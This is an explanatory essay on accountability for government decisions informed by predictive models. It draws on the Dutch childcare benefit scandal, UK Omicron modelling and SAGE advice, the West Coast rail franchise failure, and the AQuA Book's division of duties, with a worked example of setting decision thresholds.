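# Who is responsible for government decisions informed by predictive models

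## How a model informs a decision, and what accountability means

A predictive model uses equations, simulation or machine learning to turn data and assumptions into an estimate of something unknown. Public authorities use these models to make decisions about individuals, such as which benefit claims to investigate, and about whole populations, such as when to close schools during an epidemic. The law usually reserves the decision for an official or minister, who uses the model's output to inform it, a practice specialists call decision support.

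By the time the official decides, other people have already chosen what to predict, which records to use, how to treat missing or doubtful figures and how to present the result. When the decision turns out badly, it is often unclear which of these people should answer for it, and to whom.

### From question to effect

A question leads to an effect on people through data, a model, code, an output, advice and a decision, in that order. The Dutch tax authorities went through each of these steps when they scored childcare benefit claims for fraud from 2013 to 2019. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) reconstructs their system from government reports and outside inquiries.

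Dutch politicians had made the fight against fraud a priority, and the department that paid the benefit had to screen applications automatically to select which ones staff should check before any money went out. The commissioner is the official who asks for an analysis, sets its purpose and accepts it as fit for use. In the Dutch case, ministers and senior managers shared that role. The modellers were civil servants and data specialists in the department. They analysed past applications, picked several dozen indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance from home to the childcare centre, and gave each a weight. In any such project, software engineers then turn the weighted list into code, connect it to the incoming applications and keep it running. The Dutch system gave every new application a risk score.

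Someone has to set a threshold before a score can guide a decision, and here it was 0.8. Applications that scored above it went to a civil servant for checking, as did the 30 to 100 a month, depending on staff capacity, with the highest scores below it. The system approved the rest automatically. The civil servant who checked a file was the deciding official and could label the application fraudulent, but saw only the total score and no reasons for it. The model also adjusted its weights to fit the reviewers' verdicts, so one reviewer's mistake could raise the scores of later applicants. The tax authorities demanded back tens of thousands of euros from families over errors as small as a missing signature, and the government eventually resigned over the scandal.

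A health ministry that receives an epidemic projection goes through the same steps with different people. Its question might be whether hospitals will run out of beds if schools stay open. The ministry is not always the first to ask. Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, reviewed 33 studies and found that different groups had started the modelling. A crisis unit in Austria's health ministry started one effort, unpaid Israeli scientists started another, and in South Africa academics and government jointly ran a consortium. When scientists start on their own, the work may have no commissioner until an official receives the results.

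Hospitals and laboratories supply the data. Fifteen of the modelling efforts in the review used compartmental models, which divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered people and use differential equations to track the flow between them. In the simplest version, the number of new infections per day is βSI/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number of infectious people, N is the whole population and β measures how readily the disease spreads through contact. The modeller represents a school closure by lowering β, and decides how far to lower it partly by judgement. In a small academic team, the modeller often writes the code too.

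The model's output is a curve of occupied hospital beds with a range around it. The curve may be a forecast (an estimate of what will happen) or a scenario (an estimate of what would happen if stated assumptions held), and a minister who mistakes one for the other will misread it. An adviser or a committee condenses the curve into a page of advice. The minister then weighs hospital beds against lost schooling and income, which the model may leave out, and makes a decision that affects the whole population.

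Errors are easier to detect in welfare decisions than in epidemic policy. A wrongly accused family has a file and a disputed sum of money. If a minister closes schools and hospital beds stay free, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Evidence on how much epidemic models help is correspondingly limited. Rao and colleagues found no objective assessment of usefulness in any of the 33 studies. Thirty-one were modellers' descriptions of their own work, and only two gave the views of decision-makers.

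### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" has at least five senses, and people arguing about models often switch between them. Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates three of them with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she caused the deaths, but nobody would blame her for them. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she deserves blame. In either case, her job gave her a duty to check that the room was sealed and the glass was sound.

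Responsibility can also mean accountability or liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) distinguish accountable people, who must step forward to answer for a harm, from liable people, who must compensate its victims. Under strict liability, a party must pay even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong.

In the Dutch case, different people were responsible in different senses. The designers who made non-Dutch nationality a risk indicator helped to cause unfounded investigations. Managers had a duty to see that someone evaluated the model, and Sattlegger and colleagues found no indication that anyone evaluated and redesigned it. The reviewer who labelled a file fraudulent was the person most directly involved in the harm. But blame normally requires freedom to act and knowledge of what one is doing, and she had to take the cases the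 system assigned to her without knowing why it had picked them. Her ignorance would not excuse her if she had caused it herself, but it resulted from the designers' choices. Courts decide separately who pays damages, and a minister who may never have seen the scorecard has to explain the affair to parliament.

### Accountability as a relation

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave an influential definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calling it "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

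Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them but requires only that they be possible, because without that possibility an official is merely supplying information. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a disciplinary measure, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, for example, but a parliament can act on their findings.

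Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after a government office has acted, when someone has to defend what it did. This definition excludes transparency and participation, which governments also call accountability. A ministry that publishes the code of its epidemic model is being transparent, which helps a forum do its work, but publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. A welfare office that consults claimants before it buys a scoring system is inviting participation.

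Public bodies usually answer to several forums at once, each with its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A minister answers to parliament, and a welfare office answers to the courts, the auditors and the ombudsman. A university modeller answers mainly to professional peers, who will check that the equations were sound but may never ask whether the ministry used them sensibly.

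Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, show how accountability can fail even when everyone is honest. They imagine a public servant who uses rating software to rank job applicants. Her managers have trained her badly, given her little time and encouraged her to rely on the tool. When a rejected applicant asks for reasons, she truthfully says that the rating looked like the fairest method available to her. No reasonable person would accept this answer, because she does not know that the software is unsuited to this post. The applicant has no right to question her managers, whose choices mattered as much. Loi and Spielkamp argue that punishing her for the unfair result would not restore accountability either.

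### Why it is hard to find who should answer

One difficulty in assigning responsibility, the problem of many hands, predates predictive models. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) pointed out that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Bovens adds that the officials involved also change over time. Officials leave before their rules take effect and newcomers carry on practices they did not start, so an organisation's conduct grows out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

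A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, which avoids having to identify the individuals responsible, or it can summon the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers. It could also make any one member answer for everything, but this would treat a clerk who processed figures the same as a director who ordered fraud. Judging each person by their own contribution is the fairest approach, but it takes the most work.

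Thompson favours judging individuals, and in a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he criticised the excuses they offer. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be a valid excuse, because every colleague could say the same and nobody would be responsible. A modeller who says that the ministry would otherwise have bought a cruder model elsewhere is making this excuse. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of the kind that occurred were probable. Thompson concedes, however, that a forum may apportion blame as fully as it can and still find that the harm is greater than all the individual faults combined.

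Accountability is also harder in societies that rely on computers. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to it, which she later restated for machine learning in a paper with Cooper and other colleagues.

| Barrier | As Nissenbaum described it in 1996 | As restated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Different teams and firms write parts of one system, and no one answers for the whole | Developers also build on ready-made models and toolkits, which are themselves the work of many hands |
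| "Bugs" | Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of any large program | Developers can treat wrong classifications as an unavoidable part of statistics |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine, which cannot bear moral blame | Developers can point to a guaranteed error rate, or to chance |
| Ownership without liability | Firms claim strong rights over software and disclaim liability for it | Suppliers refuse independent audits as a threat to trade secrets, and manufacturers shift blame to the human user |

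Officials often encounter models with a guaranteed error rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate in tests and in practice, so its engineers can answer every complaint by saying that the system is performing as expected. A fraud model with the same accuracy would misjudge 6,000 of every 100,000 claims, and its engineers could give the same answer about each error. But people decided that 94 per cent accuracy was good enough for this use, and they can be asked to explain that decision.

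In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that no one is responsible for the errors of some machines. On his account, a person can justly be held responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because the manufacturer cannot predict what it will learn and the operator cannot inspect what it has learned. Nobody then has enough control to be responsible for a particular error. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.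 Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish this gap from the problem of many hands, in which responsible people exist but are hard to identify.

The argument applies to only part of what governments do. A standard compartmental model does not change its own rules in use, and the modeller can inspect every number in it. The Dutch scorecard did learn in use, and nobody properly oversaw its changing weights. Even so, we do not need a theory of learning machines to ask who made two of the choices behind its use. Its designers deliberately included nationality, and the department sent files to reviewers with a score but no explanation of it.

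Matthias also considered having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. He dismissed this remedy in a footnote as trivial. His example was a machine that detects cancer in places without a pathologist, and nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. Governments have adopted the remedy anyway by putting a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. The Dutch office still saved labour by reviewing only the claims that the model had selected.

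Such a reviewer may become what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for what an automated system did despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* examines several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the moral version, as the ethnographers' organisation EPIC summarises it, the nearest human operator takes the impact and the technological system stays intact. Elish studied accidents rather than office work, but a civil servant who must judge a family on an unexplained score is in much the same position.

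### Assigning duties beforehand

Lauwaert and Oimann argue, against Matthias, that a person can be responsible for harm without having control at the moment it happens. They give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer, but she knew the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. Similarly, an authority that adopts a learning system cannot predict each mistake, but it can foresee the kind of mistake the system will make. For example, a fraud model will sooner or later accuse innocent people. Officials who fail to consider this have neglected a duty of their role. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a responsibility gap where the consequences were unforeseeable. Kiener takes the opposite view to Matthias in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI brings an abundance of responsibility.

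Lauwaert and Oimann call the user the most obvious culprit, but that claim needs care when applied to a government office. The users they discuss are a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car, both of whom chose the technology. The Dutch reviewer did not choose the model, so the commander's counterpart is whoever decided that the department should use it.

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before a failure can recur. After the first failure, investigators should separate the faults of individuals from the faults in the organisation's structure. The authority should then name particular people as overseers, with a duty to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty and the failure recurs, everyone will know whom to blame, however many people were involved. The overseers need both independence and knowledge,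 but Thompson admits that these conflict, since the best information about an organisation tends to come from friends inside it.

Naming a responsible person can create a crumple zone, where she takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Sattlegger and colleagues therefore argue that designers and managers must make sure she can carry out her duty. A reviewer who must assess claims independently, for example, needs to know why the model flagged a claim and must be free to reach a different conclusion. They call this duty of designers and managers meta-task responsibility, and they argue that the Dutch developers and their superiors failed in it. The reply to Matthias is persuasive only if this duty is met. When a duty is assigned beforehand, a forum knows whom to question, but the answer will be useful only if that person had the means to do the job.

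A family whose claim scored 0.81 would want to know who set the threshold at 0.8, who decided that nationality should count, and whether the civil servant reading the file could disagree. It would also need to know which court or ombudsman would hear a complaint, and whether a successful complaint would correct the model or only that decision. A parliament investigating a school closure would ask what the ministry had requested, which assumptions came from the modellers and which from officials, who had checked the code, and what the minister had read before deciding. If the advice relied on an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined or compared, parliament would also have to ask who chose the models and who decided how much each should count.

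## The policy choices built into a model

The choice of which outcome to predict, which scenarios to run, which costs to count or what threshold to set for action can favour one policy over another before the deciding official sees any results. Modellers often make these choices because nobody else has.

### What the model predicts

A welfare office's files record which applications its reviewers judged fraudulent, not which ones actually were. The Dutch scorecard learned from these judgments, so in practice it estimated how likely a reviewer was to call an application fraudulent. If reviewers treated a missing signature as fraud, the scores reflected that view. If the department had asked its data specialists to predict which families would need help with the form, it could have used much the same records to support people.

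Sometimes a modeller settles the aim without realising it. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) gives the example of delivery routes. Someone who plans a route by hand tries to shorten it but never finds the shortest one, and the slack leaves drivers some room to adapt. An algorithm can remove the slack, and with it drivers' time to rest or talk to each other. Modellers seldom include drivers' preferences, such as where to stop for lunch. The client may have wanted the shortest route, or the modeller may have chosen to minimise distance because textbooks do.

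Public health policy usually aims to minimise disease across a whole population. Boden and McKendrick point out in *Model-Based Policymaking* (2017) that modellers who work out the "best" allocation of a measure also determine who is likely to gain or lose if a government adopts it. Their example is avian influenza, where modellers have proposed containing an outbreak at its source by culling poultry, quarantining the region and giving out antiviral drugs on a large scale. The world as a whole benefits, but the burden falls mostly on vulnerable people in low-income countries where the disease is endemic. A minister who sees only the total number of infections avoided will not learn from the model who bears this burden.

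### The threshold

Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Suppose a model gives each case a probability p that something is wrong with it, and that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 15 per cent of cases scored 0.15 really do have something wrong. Let C_FP measure how bad a false alarm (a false positive) is, and C_FN how bad a miss (a false negative) is.

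If the office acts on a case, it is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the case alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the office should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20.

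A model might score 10,000 benefit claims, giving 6,000 of them a score of 0.05, 3,000 a score of 0.15 and 1,000 a score of 0.40. If the scores are calibrated, these groups contain 300, 450 and 400 false claims, or 1,150 in all.

| | A miss costs 9 times a false alarm | A miss costs 4 times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Claims flagged | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged rightly | 850 | 400 |
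| Flagged wrongly | 3,150 | 600 |
| False claims missed | 300 | 750 |

The whole difference comes from the 3,000 claims that score 0.15. With the lower threshold, the office catches 450 more false claims but also investigates 2,550 more honest families. Both columns use the same model, with the same accuracy. The data can't show which column is better, because that depends on how much harm an investigation does compared with a wrong payment.

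Often nobody makes this choice deliberately. Many software packages turn a probability into a yes or no at 0.5 unless an engineer changes the setting, and that default treats the two errors as equally serious. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody and miss all 1,150 false claims. Staff numbers can also determine the threshold. An office that can check only 1,000 files will take those that score 0.40, however serious its managers think a missed false claim is.

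If the scores had been calibrated probabilities, the Dutch threshold of 0.8 would have meant that wrongly suspecting a family was four times as bad as missing a fraud. It is hard to believe that anyone at the tax authorities held this view, given how they treated families. More probably, nobody knew what probability a score of 0.8 stood for, since there is no sign that anyone evaluated the model.

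The commissioner should choose the ratio of false alarms to misses. False alarms harm claimants and misses harm taxpayers, and parliament is more likely than a modeller's peers to ask whether the balance is fair. Reviewers should not each choose their own ratio, because two families with the same score would then be treated differently.

In the example, the commissioner only needs to say whether a miss is more or less than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold crosses 0.15 at that ratio. The modeller's job is to draw up the table and show what each answer would do. Both also need to know what happens to a flagged family. A polite request for a missing document does the family little harm, but a demand for tens of thousands of euros can ruin it, so the two actions need different ratios.

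### Whether modellers can leave the judgement to officials

Some philosophers doubt that scientists can hand over judgements of this kind. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis inductive risk.

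In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to steps scientists take well before they reach a conclusion. One of her cases is research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Classifying the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while classifying them as healthy makes harm to people more likely. Douglas argues that scientists should consider these consequences when they decide how to treat doubtful data.

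Richard Jeffrey had already replied to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and because a mistake would matter far more with children, no single standard of proof could suit both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.15 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15. Gregor Betz renewed the defence of value-free science in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists who are unsure of a number can give a range, or say only that an outcome is possible, and keep weakening the claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it.

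Jeffrey's proposal works well in the worked example. The modeller can give the official the three groups with their sizes and probabilities, without having to judge whether a miss is four or nine times as bad as a false alarm. The official supplies that ratio and can later be asked to defend it.

The figure of 0.15 depends on what the modeller counts as fraud. Suppose that in some of the old files the family repaid the money before anyone found out whether it had lied. If the modeller counts these files as fraud, the middle group's probability is 0.25. If the modeller counts them as honest mistakes, it is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.20, the office would investigate 3,000 families under the first count but not under the second. A modeller who picks one of the counts without saying so has made the sort of judgement that Rudner and Douglas describe.

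Betz would have the modeller report the range from 0.12 to 0.25. An official with a threshold of 0.10 needs nothing more, because the whole range lies above that threshold. An official with a threshold of 0.20 still cannot decide, but now knows that the decision depends on what counts as fraud, a policy question the official ought to settle anyway.

Reporting ranges therefore returns much of the judgement to the official, as long as the modeller reports the choices that would change the action. But a modeller makes hundreds of choices and has to put some of them first, even in a full log of assumptions. Deciding which ones matter requires some idea of what the official might do and what would go wrong. Rudner and Douglas are right that this part of the judgement stays with the modeller.

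### The Omicron scenarios

British modellers faced a harder version of this problem in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was spreading quickly and nobody knew how severe it was. SPI-M-O was the committee of modellers that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice in the pandemic. In a statement of 19 December, the chairs of SPI-M-O (2021) wrote that the possible outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities". The modellers therefore could not use Jeffrey's proposal, and ministers could not apply the threshold rule. The modellers presented a range of scenarios, roughly as Betz recommends, but someone had to choose which scenarios to run.

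The day before, Fraser Nelson, editor of the British magazine *The Spectator*, had questioned the committee's co-chair, Graham Medley, about this choice on Twitter. Modellers at Medley's university, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, had assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the previous variant. When analysts at the bank JP Morgan recalculated the result for a milder Omicron, they found that Covid-19 patients would fill only a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier, a number hospitals could manage without new restrictions.

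Nelson asked why the modellers had left this possibility out. According to Nelson's *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally "only interested in situations where decisions have to be made". Nelson concluded that officials had given the modellers a narrow brief to produce bad scenarios, and that ministers might never see the most likely one.

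The UK government replied on 24 December in its *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that the modelling SAGE considered on 16 and 20 December ranged from an Omicron as severe as Delta to one a tenth as severe. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, made the same point that day in The Times, in *It’s not true COVID-19 modellers look only at worst outcomes* (2021).

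The committee's own papers show that a team at the University of Warwick had run its model at 100, 50, 20 and 10 per cent of Delta's severity. SPI-M-O used the 20 and 50 per cent runs in its summary for the meeting of 16 December, two days before the exchange on Twitter. Nelson was therefore right about the London model but not about the modelling as a whole. Even at 20 per cent of Delta's severity, Warwick's model still gave a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions a day in England without further measures. Infections were doubling about every two days, so halving the severity would have delayed a given number of admissions by only about two days.

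Newspapers had emphasised the largest figures. Sam Freedman of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, noted in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* that the modellers' figures for peak deaths without new restrictions ranged from 600 to 6,000 a day. He thought it wrong to accuse them of exaggerating. Medley and five colleagues wrote in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021) that different groups had chosen different scenarios and that it was impossible to tell which was more likely.

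None of this settles who should choose the scenarios. According to the government, officials and modellers discuss which scenarios would be useful, but only modellers choose the assumptions within each. Officials may not ask for a "better" or "worse" outcome. This rule stops officials from influencing the numbers within a scenario, but they can still affect what a minister sees through which scenarios they request.

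Medley's remark about decisions also points to a weakness. He later told THIP Media (2021), a fact-checking site, that the modellers had run milder scenarios but that these attracted less attention, partly because they called for no policy decision. Yet a minister deciding whether to close restaurants needs to know how likely it is that closing them would be pointless. In terms of the threshold rule, scenarios in which hospitals cope help a minister judge the risk of a false alarm, and a minister who never sees one will act too readily. SPI-M-O calculated on 22 December that if Omicron were 20 per cent milder than Delta, it would put four times as many people in hospital as if it were 80 per cent milder, and would call for a very different response.

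Hospital admissions were much lower than many had feared. PoliticsHome's *Why is Covid modelling so controversial* lists several possible reasons, including that many people chose to stay at home before Christmas. The London and Warwick modellers had both assumed that people would not change their behaviour voluntarily, and SPI-M-O had warned that such changes could move the peak in either direction. The lower admissions are therefore only weak evidence that anyone had chosen the wrong levels of severity.

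### The costs left out

Two months before Omicron appeared, Medley wrote in *In defence of Sage's models* that government "has to balance the harms of transmission with the harms of restrictions". Ministers had detailed estimates only of the harms of transmission. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report by the chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic (Hallett, 2025), describes this gap at length. SAGE and its modellers had no remit to consider the economy, and the government set up no equivalent body for economic advice. It relied on the Treasury, whose chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the inquiry that there was no estimate of the jobs or economic activity that would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

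In September 2020 a Treasury paper briefed the chancellor for a discussion of a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. It called the economic effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but didn't analyse what would happen to the economy if the virus spread unchecked. A month later the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". He had a projection of demand for hospital beds but only verbal descriptions of the economic effects. Without estimates of both, a minister can't compare the harm of an unnecessary lockdown with the harm of failing to impose a necessary one.

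The Treasury said in its defence that nobody could have produced a reliable figure, because the virus was new, the results depended on people's behaviour, and it was not obvious what would have happened without the lockdown. Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had the expertise, a confidence Hallett calls misplaced.

She also wants the government to try to build a single model that covers both the epidemic and the economy. Lombardelli thought such a model unworkable, though other witnesses said it was possible. A combined model would partly fill the gap, but to recommend a policy from it, someone would have to decide how much weight to give deaths, jobs and lost schooling. If the modeller did so, the most political choice would be built into the code. The modeller could avoid this by reporting each kind of harm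 separately and leaving ministers to weigh them.

### "Following the science"

Ministers often spoke as though scientists had weighed the trade-offs for them. In the month from 17 March 2020, they used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the British government's 30 press conferences. Alex Thomas, the inquiry's expert witness on political decision-making, said that ministers had used it as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister at the time, saw no danger of this because, in his view, scientists gave advice and politicians then decided.

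Hallett agrees with the critics. She thinks the phrase blurred the line between scientific advice and policy, made it harder to hold ministers to account, and may have contributed to the abuse of scientists. It also suggested that there was one settled scientific view. She prefers "informed by the science", though she concedes that this also leaves out the other considerations ministers had to balance.

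Ministers also misused particular scenarios. In autumn 2020 the modellers drafted reasonable worst-case scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. The government cited them in public to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for failed predictions, although the scenarios were not predictions.

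The Government Office for Science, whose officials ran SAGE, distinguishes advice from decisions in the same way as Hallett. Its closing submission to the inquiry (2024) said that SAGE's role was to advise, and that balancing the competing considerations was the job of elected politicians. This is correct about who takes the final decision but incomplete about who shapes the options, as some of the inquiry's own evidence shows.

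John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that the committee was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020, and that it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. No minister had ruled them out. The modellers had guessed at the politics, so ministers had less information about the policy they adopted within weeks. Hallett found more generally that the government did not state its objectives and "red lines" clearly, and that this made advisers cautious about which measures to model.

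She recommends that governments explain their strategy and objectives to their advisers. This would have helped Edmunds, but if ministers announce that they will never close schools, modellers may stop calculating what closing them would achieve, and ministers will not find out what they give up by keeping them open. It is safer for modellers to run some scenarios outside the stated limits and label them as such. Academic modellers in Britain are free to do this, and much of SPI-M-O's research was uncommissioned.

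The form of the advice can also narrow policymakers' choices. SAGE's minutes gave a single consensus view, and Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, complained that this left policymakers with too few options and steered them toward a particular course. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. Hallett judges that the consensus approach worked on balance, but she wants future minutes to state how confident advisers are and why, and she wants advisers to offer a range of options.

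Hallett also recommends that governments publish economic advice alongside scientific advice, so that the public can see what else ministers considered. In its response, the UK Government (2026) said it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but it made no similar commitment for economic advice.

### Who owns these choices

Boden and McKendrick describe a gap between estimating a risk and managing it. A modeller who reduces the uncertainty about a disease may create ethical problems for the people who must act on the result, as happened with the avian influenza models. These problems are foreseeable, but neither modellers nor policymakers are clearly responsible for them. The profession has no formal agreement on modellers' duties, and it is unclear who should establish that a model is fit for its purpose. Boden and McKendrick regard managing ethical risk as a joint task.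 They hold that modellers have a duty to consider how benefits and burdens will fall on different groups, and to tell policymakers about this.

Bellenguez and colleagues go further and argue that part of the responsibility is moving from the decision-maker to the modeller, whom they call the analyst. Decision-makers describe their needs incompletely and tend to ask for short-term gains. The modeller turns the request into a precise problem, which the tool then solves very effectively, with the request's omissions built in. Modellers are therefore under growing pressure to look beyond the client's request and consider everyone the tool will affect.

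The paper argues that this shift has a limit. Modellers work in advance, writing general rules that must fit every case. The decision-maker has practical wisdom, a knowledge of exceptions and awkward cases that comes from handling them and can't be fully written down. Responsibility is therefore shared, and the paper warns that some matters will be neglected because each side believes the other is dealing with them. The Dutch threshold may have been neglected in this way.

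The account fits some public decisions better than others. An experienced benefits officer knows things about families that no data specialist could put in a scorecard, but the Dutch reviewers saw only a score and had little chance to use that knowledge. A minister in a new epidemic has no similar cases to draw on. In both situations the decision-maker contributes less than Bellenguez and colleagues suppose, and the modeller makes more of the real choice without the legal power to do so.

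Boden and McKendrick suggest that scientists and policymakers define the question together before anyone builds the model, and that advisory groups with ethical expertise warn modellers about foreseeable harms and oversee how their advice becomes policy. Such a group could have asked who would bear the cost of culling poultry, or why nationality was included in a scorecard. It would also involve more people in the decision, so a government that creates one needs to say who must respond to its warnings.

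## Dividing the work between officials, modellers and software engineers

The British civil service's *AQuA Book* (2025) sets out in unusual detail who should do what when officials rely on a model. AQuA stands for analytical quality assurance. The book comes from the Government Analysis Function, the network of economists, statisticians and other analysts in government departments, and covers everything they produce, from pension forecasts to machine learning. The first edition appeared in 2015, after a model contributed to the collapse of a competition to run a railway.

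### The rail competition

In January 2012 the Department for Transport invited companies to bid for the InterCity West Coast franchise, the right to run long-distance trains on one of Britain's main lines for more than 13 years. A company could win by promising the government large payments, then go bankrupt if passenger revenue fell short. The department therefore planned to make the parent companies of risky bidders provide a loan to cover the payments.

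Officials used a model to work out how large each loan should be. It ran a bid through 500 possible futures for the economy, and the loan was supposed to be large enough that the train company would fail in no more than 22 of them (4.4 per cent). The Laidlaw Inquiry, led by a non-executive member of the department's own board, found that the project team had known from an early stage that the model was meant for a different task, calibrating a clause that adjusted the company's payments to economic growth. The team had no time to build another. The model also gave its results in constant prices, which exclude inflation. Officials took them for cash sums and so understated the loans by nearly 50 per cent.

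A committee of senior officials then set the loans by its own judgement instead of using the published method, at £190 million for First Group and £40 million for Virgin. Officials told the minister in writing that the loans came from the 4.4 per cent calculation, and she approved the award to First. Virgin went to court, and the government cancelled the competition in October.

The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found that the project had more than one senior responsible owner, the official who is supposed to answer for a project from start to finish. Nobody rechecked the model when the department gave it a new purpose. The Office put the known cost of staff, lawyers and advisers at £8.9 million or more, and expected the full cost to be higher.

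Laidlaw held the department responsible rather than its outside advisers, but he chose not to name the officials concerned. The department had also told his team not to ask officials about their personal culpability, because the answers might prejudice its own staff investigations. His report therefore identifies the committees that acted wrongly but not the individuals responsible.

The heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the top official at the Treasury, to find out how well departments checked their models. His team collected details of about 500 models that important decisions depended on. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that each of these models have a single senior responsible owner throughout its life. The owner need not be a specialist, but has to sign to confirm that the checks were adequate, that users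 understand the model's limits and that they are using its output appropriately. If someone wants to use the model for a new purpose, the owner has to confirm all this again. Nobody should use the model if the owner cannot sign.

Under this rule, one official would have had to approve the change from using the rail model to calibrate a clause to using it to set loans. The rule would not have stopped the committee from ignoring the model, or the committee's colleagues from misinforming the minister.

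### Who proposes, who checks and who signs

A working group formed after Macpherson's review wrote the first AQuA Book. The book divides the work among a commissioner, a modeller (called the analyst), an assurer and an approver. The assurer independently checks the modeller's work, and the approver, usually a senior analyst, confirms that the checking was good enough.

The work begins with scoping. The commissioner explains the problem, its constraints and, if possible, how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. The modeller turns this into a written specification, which the commissioner signs. A threshold such as the Dutch 0.8 would belong in the specification. The assurer may check that it reflects what the commissioner and modeller agreed, and the approver makes sure there are people and plans for the checks.

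At the design stage, the modeller proposes the method, the data and the tests. The commissioner signs the design after confirming that it will answer the question, and the assurer reviews the plan to see whether later checks will be possible. The approver may have little to do at this point unless the analysis is critical.

The modeller then carries out the analysis, tests it and documents both. The assurer reviews these tests, adds others if necessary and reports errors, which the modeller has to deal with. If the method changes, the commissioner reviews the change.

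At delivery, the modeller describes the limits of the results, and the assurer tells the approver how well the work was scoped, carried out and checked. The approver questions the evidence and signs off the work. The commissioner accepts the analysis and should use it only as specified.

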